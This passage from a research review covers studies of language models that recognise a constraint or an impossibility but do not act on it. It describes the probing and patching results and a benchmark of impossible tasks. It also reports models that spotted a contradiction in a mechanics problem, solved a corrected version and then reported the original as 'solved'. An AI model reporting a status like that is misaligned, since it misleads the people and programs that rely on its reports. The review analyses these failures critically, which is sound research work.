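Li, Krishnan and Padman looked for the same gap inside two open models. A probe of the models' activations detected whether a prompt contained the constraint, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied activations from a prompt that stated the constraint into the ordinary prompt. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 590 on average and had little effect on prompts without the constraint. It made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-20B.

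They conclude that the models encode the constraint but fail to use it. The patching result supports this for Qwen3-14B, because sufficiently strong information about the constraint changed the model's answer. The probe is weaker evidence because the two versions of a question differed in more than the constraint, so it may have learned to recognise how the prompts without the constraint were written. Copying activations at a single layer can also miss information that GPT-OSS-20B uses elsewhere.

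*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied a related failure with 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or fuelling a battery-powered car at a petrol station. Each prompt surrounds the impossible step with numbers that encourage calculation. The right response is to point out the problem and refuse to produce a plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did so 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. More numbers in the prompt made failure more likely.

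These rates overstate how often models would fail in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote the prompts until a strong model failed and kept the ones that made it fail. They also report that GLM-5.1 went along with the task 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem, but this figure excludes replies in which it recognised the problem and refused. With those replies included, the published rates imply that GLM-5.1 went along with the task about 62% of the time when it recognised the problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 about 20%.

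The models usually had the relevant knowledge. Wu and colleagues took replies in which four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked the models about the physical fact on its own. The models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. Telling a model to check first whether the task was feasible also helped. However, the test set has no matching feasible tasks, so a model could have improved just by judging more tasks infeasible in general.

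Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, included matching tasks and tested newer models. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one solvable problem and one containing a fact that makes the described situation impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 millimetres, but in the impossible version a gauge shows that the end has moved down by 2.84 millimetres. The models had to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not warn them that a problem might be faulty.

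GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90. They pointed out the contradiction in all 12 replies, but in 11 they then solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". A program that reads only the status would miss the fault, though a person reading the whole reply would usually learn about it. Some older or smaller models did worse, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which rejected only two of the impossible problems.

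Without the solvable versions, GPT-OSS-120B would have received undeserved credit for rejecting 10 of the 30 impossible problems. It also rejected 14 of the 30 solvable ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

Yang and Wang also replaced the answer option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for a description of the defect. Three of four models then rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones.

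The mechanics problems state the fact that causes the conflict, so a model can find the contradiction by calculating. In the car-wash question, the model has to supply the requirement itself, because the text doesn't state it. The perfect scores of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are therefore only indirect evidence of how well they notice hidden constraints. Nobody appears to have published results on the 100 everyday pairs for models released since August 2026.
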